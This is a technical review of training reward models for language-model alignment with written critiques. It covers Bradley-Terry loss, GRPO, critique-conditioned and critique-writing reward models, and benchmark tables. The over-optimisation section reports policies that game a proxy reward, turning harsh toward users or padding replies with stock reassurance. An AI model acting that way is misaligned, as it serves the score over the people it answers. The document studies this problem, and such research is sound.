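# Training reward models for language model alignment with critiques and natural-language feedback

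## How reward models are trained and where critiques come in

A reward model is a slightly modified language model that takes a prompt and an answer and rates how good the answer is. Developers use these ratings to train a second language model, the policy, to produce answers that are rated higher. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow requests, fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers, then sample answers from the language model and use the reward model's ratings to adjust it.

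Reward models are used because good judges are slow and expensive. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Christine Ye and Joe Benton (2026) trained policies directly on an expert's scores, using up to roughly 100,000 graded answers per run. Their expert was a strong language model. Few human experts would grade that many answers, so people judge a sample and the reward model predicts their judgments of the rest.

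For most of RLHF's history, the judgement used to train a reward model was only a choice between two answers. Critique-based methods add a critique, which is a written assessment of an answer's strengths and faults. A person or a stronger model, called the teacher, writes the critique.

### From a label to a score

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator picked, but not why. To train a scorer on many of these labels, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which normally outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The new layer, a linear head, takes the model's internal state at the final token of the answer and outputs one number. The result is a scalar reward model, a term that also covers models that read or write a critique before they output their number. A generative reward model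 gives its judgement as text, usually a critique followed by a verdict or a score.

The labels don't specify what number any single answer should get. The link comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, and dividing top and bottom by $p_i$, makes that chance depend only on the difference between two scores:

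$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{r_j-r_i}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then makes the labels people actually gave as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, $\sigma(-1.5)$ is about 0.18 and the loss is about 1.70. A tie gives a loss of about 0.69. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the $\sigma$ value, so it is about four and a half times as large for the misordered pair as for the correctly ordered one.

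The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss, 0.20, as scores of 2.0 and 0.5, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to shift all their reward models to a common zero before comparing them.

Some annotators also record how strongly they prefer the chosen answer. Developers can then subtract a margin from the score difference before applying $\sigma$, using a larger margin for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, the correctly ordered pair above has a loss of 0.47 instead of 0.20, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Lambert reports that Meta used a margin for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. A margin conveys how much better an answer is, but not why it is better.

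The standard measure of a trained reward model is its static accuracy, which is how often it picks the preferred answer on a fixed test set. Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues (2024) use this measure in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* and state the assumption behind it, that higher accuracy correlates with better downstream policies. Much of the literature relies on this assumption.

### What the label leaves out

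*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two answers to a question about the main causes of the French Revolution. Answer A, which is labeled as better, lists an economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the debts from France's part in the American Revolutionary War. Answer B attributes the revolution mainly to Louis XVI being a weak leader who couldn't control the country, and to people wanting a democracy like America's.

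A reward model could lower its loss on this pair by learning that historical accuracy matters, but it could do equally well by learning that long lists of causes are better than short ones, or that formal vocabulary is better. Training on more pairs should rule out wrong explanations that don't match people's choices across the whole dataset, but some wrong explanations do match. Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues give length as a known example, since RLHF can end up favouring longer responses.

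The one-sentence human critique of the same pair is that B contains historical inaccuracies, such as blaming the revolution on the king's weakness, while A is accurate. This rules out both length and vocabulary as explanations for the preference.

Wang and colleagues also show a generative reward model's output for this pair. The model correctly picks A and praises its structure, but only after stating that both answers are factually correct. Training on labels alone would give this output full reward. The alternative is to add a process reward, which scores the quality of the critique separately from whether the verdict was right.

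### Training the policy on the score

The usual algorithms for training policies need a number for each answer, so a critique has to be converted into one. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, lists this extra processing as a possible drawback of critiques and their detail as an advantage.

One common algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples several outputs for the same prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.61, so the adjusted scores are about +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely. To keep the model from changing too much, GRPO caps how far each update can move the probabilities and penalizes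 distance from a frozen copy of the starting model. In the standard version, every token in an answer gets the same adjusted score, so a sound paragraph in a bad answer is penalized along with the rest. GRPO can also train a generative reward model. The outputs in the group are then critiques with verdicts, and in the simplest version each scores 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

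Best-of-N sampling is a cruder method that samples N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. Researchers like it because they can see the effect of selecting on a score without a training run. It still shifts the distribution of answers. Gao and colleagues measure this shift with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

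Both methods optimise a proxy reward, the score the policy trains on, in place of the expert reward, a costlier score from human experts or a much stronger model. The two rise together at first. Over-optimisation is the point after which the proxy reward keeps rising while the expert reward falls. Gao and colleagues charted this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) follows the same design. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, found over-optimisation when training an assistant to be harmless. Their over-trained policies became too harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or padded replies with stock reassurance that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for".

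Part of the trouble is policy drift, in which the policy's answers move away during training from those the teacher gave feedback on. Bai and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the same model that had written the answer pairs for their reward model. They suspected that this match would help, at least in the early phases. Later in training, the reward model scores kinds of answers that nobody compared or criticised.

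### The first uses of written feedback

Researchers trained policies on written feedback before they trained reward models on it. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, argued that a comparison conveys too little information per judgement. They had a model summarise 100 Reddit posts, wrote feedback on each summary themselves, and had the model use the feedback to produce 20 rewrites of each summary. They then used an automatic similarity measure to pick the rewrite closest to the feedback, and trained GPT-3 on the chosen rewrites without a reward model. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, against 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries.

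A larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), used hired annotators and up to 5,000 posts. With 100 pieces of feedback, the method did worse than the off-the-shelf model it had beaten in the first study. Scheurer and colleagues suspect this was because the researchers' comments in the first study often spelled out what a better summary should include, while the crowd's comments varied more. With all 5,000, the trained policy beat human-written summaries 31% of the time (a harder test, since these summaries were much better than the Reddit users' own). They also trained a separate reward model on preference labels only, without the text feedback. Best-of-64 sampling with this reward model, applied to the off-the-shelf model, beat every policy that had trained on text. Applied to the feedback-trained policy, it reached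 51%, so the text and the labels each contributed something.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on human-written critiques of summaries, such as a note that a summary should have mentioned that its story takes place in a video game. Human labellers who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to answer, criticise and revise, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. They also found signs that even large models have relevant knowledge about flaws that they don't put into their critiques, which is a problem for anyone planning to use such a model as a teacher. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained only the critic, rewarding it when a fixed GPT-3 revised its own output well. They noted that the overwhelming majority of earlier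 work had instead fine-tuned the model doing the task.

Constitutional AI uses both critiques and a reward model, but the critiques don't train the reward model. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer against one of 16 written principles, and revises it. The policy then trains on the revisions. In the second stage, a model picks the less harmful of two answers, and a scalar reward model learns from those picks, mixed with human labels for helpfulness. In one variant, the judging model reasons in writing before it picks, but the reward model learns only from the probabilities of its choice. Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision directly, without a critique. Small models did worse this way, but large models showed no noticeable difference. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated.

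### Where text can enter a reward model

Wu classifies reward models by whether they output a number, a critique, or both. For training with critiques, it is more useful to classify them by where the critique enters the training process.

The most direct way to use a critique is to give it to the reward model as input. Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues have a language model write a critique of each answer, attach it to the answer, and use the Bradley-Terry loss to train a scalar reward model on both. The trained reward model then needs a critique for every answer it scores, including each one the policy produces during its own training. If a different writer produces these critiques, the result is critique mismatch, meaning that they differ from the critiques the reward model was trained on.

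The scorer can also write the critique itself before giving its verdict or score. Sources disagree on how well this works. Lambert says that generative reward models tend to score lower than existing reward models on reward-model tests, while Wang and colleagues say they are significantly more accurate and robust than scalar models.

When a reward model writes out the reasons for its judgments, human critiques can be used to grade those reasons. Wang and colleagues give the model extra credit when the main points of its critique overlap with those of a human critique. *EnGRICH* (2026) goes further by extracting reusable criteria from human critiques and using them to grade reasons on data that has labels but no human critiques.

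A critique usually points to a specific problem, such as a wrong date or a missing step, but a single score for the whole answer doesn't show where the problem is. Some methods therefore map the critique to parts of the answer and reward each part separately. Wu describes a related method, Fine-Grained RLHF, in which the feedback covers segments of an answer and addresses relevance, factual accuracy and completeness.

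All of this can happen once, before the policy starts training, but the policy then drifts. Christine Ye and Joe Benton (2026) instead update the feedback during training. They train the policy against the proxy reward until the expert reward starts to fall, then collect new written feedback on the policy's current outputs, update the proxy and resume training. In their fine-tuned version, which updates at fixed intervals, the proxy learns to write out the expert's full assessment before giving a score, so it produces its own critiques and the expert keeps correcting them.

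## Scoring an answer together with a teacher's critique

In 2024 Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues tested the most direct use of critiques, which is to give them to a scalar reward model as extra input. They repeated the experiment with six teachers and three starting models, so their results also show how much the outcome depends on which teacher writes the critiques.

### How the critique enters the score

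The method starts from ordinary preference data, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. The teacher writes a short paragraph on how helpful and correct each answer is. It handles each answer in a separate request and sees only the prompt and that answer, without the other answer or the label. This probably loses some information, since faults can be easier to spot side by side, but the same request can later be used for a new answer that has no label and no second answer to compare it with.

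One prompt in the paper asks for uses for a paperclip. The preferred answer lists holding papers together, marking pages and a few others. GPT-4 Turbo's critique calls the answer correct but short on creativity, and names missing uses such as ejecting a phone's SIM card. The critique from LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the smallest teacher, also calls for more creative suggestions but doesn't offer any. Command R+ describes the same list as "creative and practical". A reward model trained on one teacher's critiques could easily misinterpret those from another.

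Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues then paste each critique after its answer and train on the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,\,y_+{:}c_+)-r(x,\,y_-{:}c_-)-m\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_+$ and $y_-$ are the chosen and rejected answers, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are their critiques, the colon denotes concatenation, and $m$ is the margin. The baseline reward model is trained with the same loss without the critiques.

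Training updates all of the reward model's weights and leaves the teacher's unchanged. The loss only trains the reward model to learn which of this teacher's remarks tend to accompany winning answers, whether or not the remarks are true. A teacher that praises good and bad answers alike therefore contributes almost nothing.

The reward model learns the patterns in one teacher's critiques, so it still needs critiques from that teacher after training. In all of these experiments, the same teacher critiqued the training and test answers, so the results don't show how much worse the reward model would perform with a different teacher's critiques. Each answer also needs its own critique, so a reinforcement learning run that scores 100,000 answers would need 100,000 critiques.

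### The training data and the tests

The training set has 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each labelled by one person. Annotators couldn't declare a tie, and they rated about 87% of the chosen answers only "slightly better" than the rejected ones. Many of the labels are therefore close calls, where a written reason might help most. Each reward model was trained on the data for a single pass, because longer training led to overfitting.

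Six models served as teachers. By reputation at the time, the weakest was Meta's LLaMA2-7B-Chat and the strongest was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The others were LLaMA2-70B-Chat, Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, and Command R (35 billion parameters) and Command R+ (103 billion) from Cohere, where most of the researchers worked. All six are now far behind current models.

The reward models started from three checkpoints. Two of them, LLaMA2-7B Base and Command-35B Base, are base models, trained to predict text but not yet to follow requests. The third was Command R, which Cohere made by training Command-35B Base further, including on a large amount of preference data.

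The main test was RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is better for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. The pairs fall into four sections. Chat mostly compares answers from strong models with answers from weaker ones. Chat Hard contains trick questions, and many of its rejected answers look good but respond to a slightly different prompt. Safety tests whether a reward model prefers refusals when a request is dangerous, but not when a harmless request contains alarming words. Reasoning matches correct code and mathematics with faulty versions. Random guessing scores 50%. The four sections count equally in the overall score, even though Reasoning has four times as many pairs as Chat.

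Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues also tested on PandaLM, a set of 762 prompts with answers from various language models, which three people had labelled independently.

### Results by teacher

The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent, calculated as the unweighted average of the four section scores that Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues published.

| Teacher | LLaMA2-7B Base | Command-35B Base | Command R |
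|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Command R | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

On the two base checkpoints, critiques helped in 11 of 12 cases, and GPT-4 Turbo's helped most by a wide margin. The paper's text reports gains of 16 and 14 points from those critiques, but the published section scores give only 8 and 12 points when sections are weighted equally, or about 12 on both checkpoints when questions are weighted equally.

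The exception is the smallest teacher on the smallest checkpoint, where LLaMA2-7B-Chat's critiques lowered average accuracy by 2.7 points. Accuracy fell from 64% to 49% on Chat Hard, from 60% to 39% on Safety and from 55% to 43% on Reasoning, but a rise from 20% to 57% on Chat offset much of this in the average. On Command-35B Base, the same teacher's critiques raised the average by 0.8 points. Perhaps a larger reward model is better at discounting bad critiques, although the two checkpoints differ in more than size.

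Without critiques, the reward model built on LLaMA2-7B Base preferred the wrong answer in 80% of Chat pairs, which is much worse than guessing. It must have learned a preference opposite to the test's, but Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues don't identify it. Chat is supposed to be the easy section, and all 20 of the best open models that Lambert and colleagues listed scored above 80% on it. The problem seems to come from the small training set, because Chat accuracy reached 91% in the runs with 10,000 training pairs.

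Critiques helped least when the reward model was built on Command R. Critiques from five of the six teachers, including Command R itself, lowered its average accuracy by between 4 and 8 points. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the average by 0.9 points, but only because accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 74% to 82%. Accuracy fell on the other three sections. If every question is weighted equally, the gain becomes a loss of 0.6 points, which means that critiques from all six teachers lowered accuracy. On PandaLM, critiques from all six teachers cut accuracy from 63% to between 51% and 55%, and GPT-4 Turbo's cut it the most.

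Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues suggest that Command R's earlier preference training had already taught it most of what the critiques could add. That would explain why the critiques didn't help, but not why they lowered the score by 8 points. Perhaps Command R had learned to judge answers without critiques, and 5,000 examples were too few for it to adapt to judging them with critiques attached. The choice of checkpoint mattered more than the critiques, since Command R without critiques scored higher (69.5) than Command-35B Base with critiques from the best teacher.

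A later replication had somewhat better results. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained this method on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, another instruction-tuned model, using a broad mix of chat, mathematics, coding and safety data. The resulting model scored 87.3 on RewardBench, against 86.4 for a plain reward model trained on the same preference data. Critiques apparently don't always hurt a well-trained starting model, but 0.9 points is a small gain for a method that needs a teacher's critique for every answer.

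### What makes one teacher better than another

Model size is a rough guide to critique quality. Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues assessed the critiques themselves with an automatic measure that breaks each one into separate claims. Precision is the share of those claims that are factual, and recall is how much of a GPT-4 reference critique they cover. LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored lowest on both, with 0.63 for precision and 0.55 for recall. Command R+ had the highest precision, 0.77, and Mixtral had the highest recall, 0.66.

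Mixtral and Command R+ have nearly the same combined score on the two measures, 0.644 and 0.642. Yet on Command-35B Base, Command R+'s critiques added about 5 points and Mixtral's about 1. This is weak evidence that accuracy matters more than coverage, because it comes from only two teachers and Mixtral's critiques helped more on Command R. The measure is of little use for judging GPT-4 Turbo, since its standard is a GPT-4 model's critiques.

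The researchers also trained on a small number of critiques written by people early in the project. They report slightly higher accuracy than with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, but don't give the figures.

Critiques helped most on Chat Hard and Reasoning, where an answer can look good and still be wrong. On Chat Hard, the reward models got worse as the training set grew, but the ones with critiques got worse more slowly. This fits the idea that a reward model trained on labels alone can learn to rely on surface features. Yu and colleagues found a related problem in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where most of the chosen answers come from people, the rejected ones come from GPT-4, and the two mark their final answers differently. When they removed that difference, a plain reward model lost 3.4 points, while their own reward models, which write critiques before scoring, lost less than one point.

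### How many labels a critique replaces

Labels from people are expensive, so Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues also asked how many pairs without critiques it takes to match 5,000 pairs with critiques. Starting from Command-35B Base, they trained reward models on 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs without critiques, and looked for the number of pairs needed to match the score obtained with each teacher's critiques.

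| Teacher of the 5,000 critiqued pairs | Plain pairs with the same score | Plain pairs per critiqued pair |
|---|---|---|
| Command R | about 62,000 | about 12 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | about 62,000 | about 12 |
| Command R+ | about 90,000 | about 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 | more than 40 |

The paper's headline figure, that one high-quality critique is worth roughly 40 ordinary preference pairs, was therefore obtained with GPT-4 Turbo. The figure is per pair, and each pair has two critiques, so one critique is worth about 20 ordinary pairs.

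The estimates depend on how the average is calculated. If the plain reward model's Chat accuracy rose from 25% at 5,000 pairs to 91% at 10,000, that alone would add about 16 points to an average that weights the sections equally. If the other sections held steady, the model's average would then be 73%, above the 68% achieved with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. The claim about 200,000 pairs is easier to believe if every question counts equally, because the Chat improvement then adds only 8 points. Much of the gain from the extra labels came from correcting low accuracy on Chat, an easy section.

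The advantage also shrinks with more data. Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues added Command R+'s critiques to the larger training sets too, and by 200,000 pairs the reward models with and without them scored about the same. They report results with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques only for a small training set. The reward model trained on that set outscored the plain model trained on 200,000 pairs, but it is unknown whether the critiques would still help if added to all 200,000. The method looks useful for a developer with few labels and a base model, but a developer with a large preference dataset has much less reason to pay for it.

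### Is the reward model only copying its teacher?

A strong teacher's critique might raise the score simply because it reveals the teacher's opinion. The reward model would then be learning to reproduce the teacher's judgements of which answer is better, which is called distillation.

To test this, Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to score each test answer from 0 to 10, and counted a pair as correct if the preferred answer scored higher. They then repeated the test with a critique before each score. The table compares these results with two direct-judgement results from other sources: Command R+'s entry on the public RewardBench leaderboard, and the result Yu and colleagues list for the GPT-4 Turbo version that served as a teacher.

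| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+, score only | 54.6 | 27.7 | 67.1 | 6.7 | 39.0 |
| Command R+, critique then score | 56.7 | 36.4 | 72.9 | 36.9 | 50.7 |
| Command R+, leaderboard entry | 95.1 | 57.6 | 55.6 | 70.4 | 69.7 |
| Reward model on Command-35B Base with Command R+'s critiques | 30.7 | 71.5 | 61.8 | 81.4 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, judging directly | 95.3 | 74.3 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
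| Reward model on Command R with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 | 70.4 |

The trained reward model easily beats its teacher on the harder sections, judging by the first two rows. Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues conclude that critiques transfer knowledge and also act as a kind of written reasoning that helps the final judgement.

But Command R+ got 6.7% on Reasoning mostly because it often gave both answers the same score, which the researchers counted as wrong. Ties usually get half a point. Even if every missed Reasoning pair had been a tie, half points would lift the teacher only to 53%, or 68% with critiques, still below the reward model's 81%.

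A better way to break ties is to average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*). Two answers that both get a 7 can come out at, say, 6.8 and 7.3. GPT-4o had tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and this method picked the right answer in 72% of those ties. At that rate, Command R+ with critiques could reach at most 82% on Reasoning, about the same as the reward model. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that asking a judge to reason first often made its scores less accurate, so the benefit that Command R+ got from writing critiques may not carry over to other judges.

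The leaderboard entry shows more directly how much the test understated the teacher's accuracy. Under the leaderboard's setup, Command R+ got 70% on Reasoning and had a higher average than any reward model trained with its critiques. GPT-4 Turbo beat the best reward model trained with its critiques by almost 16 points. That model's low Chat accuracy explains most of the gap, but even with 91% on Chat it would average only about 84%. Since the teacher has to read every answer anyway, a developer with access to GPT-4 Turbo would have done better on this benchmark by asking it to judge the answers itself.

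The Chat Hard scores are the best evidence against pure distillation. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model trained from Command R on human labels alone each scored 74%. Adding GPT-4 Turbo's critiques to the labels raised the reward model's score to 82%. With Command-35B Base as the starting model, adding critiques raised the score from 69% to 80%. A reward model that only copied its teacher would be unlikely to beat it, so the labels and critiques seem to carry different information on trick questions. On Safety and Reasoning, the reward model did no better than its teacher.

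These results don't show how much of the gain comes from the teacher's reasons and how much from its overall opinion of the answer. Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues didn't include a control that would help separate the two, such as training a reward model on answers with only the teacher's score attached and measuring how much of the gain remains.

### Accuracy without a policy

Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these reward models. They name this as a limitation and cite earlier work in which more accurate reward models led to better policies.

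Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested that link with *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark of the same kind. The link held up well for best-of-N sampling. When they used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tests, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. They then trained policies with 17 reward models using PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that GRPO simplifies. Very inaccurate reward models produced worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from about 50% to 68% on the benchmark produced similarly good ones, provided they suited the policy being trained.

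When the reward model and the policy started from different models or were trained on different prompts, the policy often failed to improve, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning.

A gain of 5 or 10 points from critiques would therefore probably help a developer who uses the reward model to choose among finished answers. It could make little or no difference in reinforcement learning, where having a teacher critique every answer also costs the most. The replication doesn't show whether the gain helps in practice either, because Yu and colleagues left this method out when they tested their own reward models with best-of-16 sampling.

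## Reward models that write a critique before scoring

The reward model that Zihuiwen Ye and colleagues built can't score an answer until a teacher model has critiqued it. A few months later, in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to write the critique itself, so it needs a teacher only during training. Their model, CLoud, reads a prompt and an answer, writes a few paragraphs about the answer, and then outputs a score.

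### Training in three stages

An ordinary scalar reward model can't generate text because a reward head has replaced the layer that predicts tokens. CLoud has both the layer and the reward head, so it can write a critique before it produces a score. The layer and the head share the rest of the network.

The training prompts cover general chat, instruction following and reasoning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt. The teacher, the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, picked the better answer and wrote a critique of each one in a separate request. The request asked for all the good and bad points and forbade a numerical score.

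In the first stage, Ankner and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3 base model, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, to reproduce the teacher's critiques. In the second, the fine-tuned model wrote its own critique of every answer in the dataset, and these replaced the teacher's. The preference labels stayed the same. In the third, they added the reward head and trained the whole model on the new dataset with a joint loss:

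$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLoud}}=\underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+,\hat c_+)-r(x,y_-,\hat c_-)\big)}_{\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\big(-\log p(\hat c_+\mid x,y_+)-\log p(\hat c_-\mid x,y_-)\big)}_{\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}$$

Here $\hat c_+$ and $\hat c_-$ are the model's own critiques of the chosen and rejected answers. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the critique as extra input. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is low when the model assigns high probability to its stored critiques, and $\lambda$ sets its weight (1.25 worked best for the 8B model and 0.75 for the 70B model). The SFT term is meant to preserve the model's ability to write critiques while the Bradley-Terry loss changes the shared weights, and to stop the model from overfitting to the scores. By this stage the model has nothing new to learn from the critiques, since it wrote them itself.

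The second stage trains the reward head on CLoud's own critiques because the head will score from these after training, when there are no more teacher critiques. CLoud's critiques are presumably less accurate than the teacher's. If the 405B model writes that a proof contains a sign error, the proof probably does, but the same sentence from an 8B model is weaker evidence. By training on the 8B model's critiques, the head can learn how much weight to give them and when to rely on the answer instead.

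The head does this in one of the paper's examples. The problem is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The right answer is −2, but the rejected answer contains a sign error and gives −1. The 70B model labels −1 correct in its critique, yet scores this answer 0.005, against 0.019 for the right one. The score can therefore be right when the critique is wrong, so a developer can't rely on the critique to explain the score.

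### Gains over an ordinary reward model

Ankner and colleagues compared CLoud with a plain reward model trained on the same labels, tuning the learning rate for each. On RewardBench, CLoud's average accuracy was 4.65 points higher at 8B and 5.84 points higher at 70B, with gains in all four sections. On Chat and Safety, the 8B CLoud model beat the 70B plain model.

"Critique-out-Loud Reward Models" also reports a best-of-16 test on ArenaHard, a set of 500 demanding user requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each request, the reward model picked one, and a judge compared the pick with an answer from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. CLoud's picks won more often than the plain reward model's, by 1.84 percentage points at 8B and 0.89 at 70B. The 70B reward model therefore gained more than the 8B one in static accuracy but less in the quality of its picks. Perhaps a better reward model can add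 little when choosing among only 16 answers from one small model.

The judge in this test was Llama-3.1-405B, which had also written the critiques and set the labels, using ArenaHard's judging prompt for the labels. Both reward models could have learned the judge's preferences from those labels, but CLoud also trained on two critiques per pair that the judge had written. Its extra wins could mean that it picks better answers, or only that it predicts this judge more closely. Ankner and colleagues didn't repeat the test with people or another model as judge.

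The RewardBench gain is better evidence, since the 405B model did not help label that benchmark. But nobody has shown that people would prefer the responses CLoud picks, or that the method works as well when people set the training labels and a model writes the critiques. Ankner and colleagues tried only one teacher, so their results can't show how much CLoud depends on a strong teacher.

An outside team found a much smaller benefit when it rebuilt CLoud as a baseline for its own generative reward model (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*). The team started from Gemma-2-27B, used DeepSeek-V2.5 as the teacher, and trained separate models to write critiques and to score responses. Averaged over four benchmarks, the rebuilt CLoud scored 68.7 and a plain reward model scored 68.6.

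Although the average was even, the gaps on individual benchmarks were large. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the rebuilt CLoud led by 63.4 to 57.9, entirely because of the harmlessness questions. On PPE Correctness, a set of problems with checkable answers, it trailed by 62.4 to 66.7 overall and by 59.0 to 68.8 on the coding problems. This fits poorly with the idea that critiques help most with reasoning. The rebuild differs from the original in too many ways to count as a failed replication, but it shows that a gain of five points isn't guaranteed.

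### Critique mismatch

To test whether the second stage matters, Ankner and colleagues trained a version of CLoud without it. Its reward head was trained on the teacher's critiques but scored from the model's own, a clear case of critique mismatch. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Test | CLoud against plain model | Effect of training on the teacher's critiques instead | Mismatched version against plain model |
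|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 8B | +4.65 | −5.60 | −0.95 |
| RewardBench, 70B | +5.84 | −3.03 | +2.81 |
| Best-of-16, 8B | +1.84 | −3.31 | −1.47 |
| Best-of-16, 70B | +0.89 | −1.56 | −0.67 |

At 8B, the mismatch hurt the model more than the critiques had helped it, so a developer who skipped the second stage would have done better without critiques. At 70B, the mismatched model kept about half of the RewardBench gain but still picked slightly worse answers than the plain model. The 70B model probably lost less because it imitates the teacher more closely, so its critiques differ less from the ones its head was trained on.

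The experiment may overstate how harmful mismatch is in general. The same model wrote the critiques and set the labels, so its critique of an answer often reveals the label. A head trained on such critiques can reach a low loss by relying on their tone and neglecting the answer, which fails when a weaker model writes the critiques. If people had set the labels, the teacher's critiques would have predicted them less well, and training would have pushed the head to rely more on the answer.

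Ankner and colleagues call their two versions of CLoud "on-policy" and "off-policy", where "policy" means the model that writes the critiques, not the language model that the reward model helps to train. Critique mismatch, a change in the critiques, can make even a reward model's first score inaccurate, including when the answer comes from the training set. Policy drift, a change in the answers, begins only as the language model trains. Having CLoud write its own critiques addresses critique mismatch but not policy drift. The best-of-16 test couldn't reveal drift because Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers in both the training data and the test.

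### Human critiques in MM-RLHF

Ankner and colleagues regarded human critiques as the ideal and used a model's critiques as an approximation. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected human critiques for models that answer questions about images and videos. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored and ranked answers to about 30,000 questions and wrote down their reasons. Image questions that called for long answers took them over eight minutes each on average.

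The annotators' notes were accurate but terse, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o expand them, with strict instructions not to add anything speculative. They then jointly trained a 7B reward model to write the expanded critiques and score answers. The scoring head trained only on the annotated critiques, because the model's own critiques would have been poor early in training. In use, the head scores answers using the model's own critiques. When the 8B CLoud model was trained and used this way, it lost its whole advantage over the plain reward model.

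Zhang and colleagues tested several versions on 170 pairs of answers. The last column shows a stricter measure, which counts a question as correct only if the model correctly ranks every pair of answers to it.

| Version of the reward model | Pairs correct | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| No critique training | 75% | 50% |
| Trained on the annotators' raw notes | 79% | 57% |
| Trained on the expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
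| Trained on the expanded notes and given annotated critiques when scoring | 93% | 87% |

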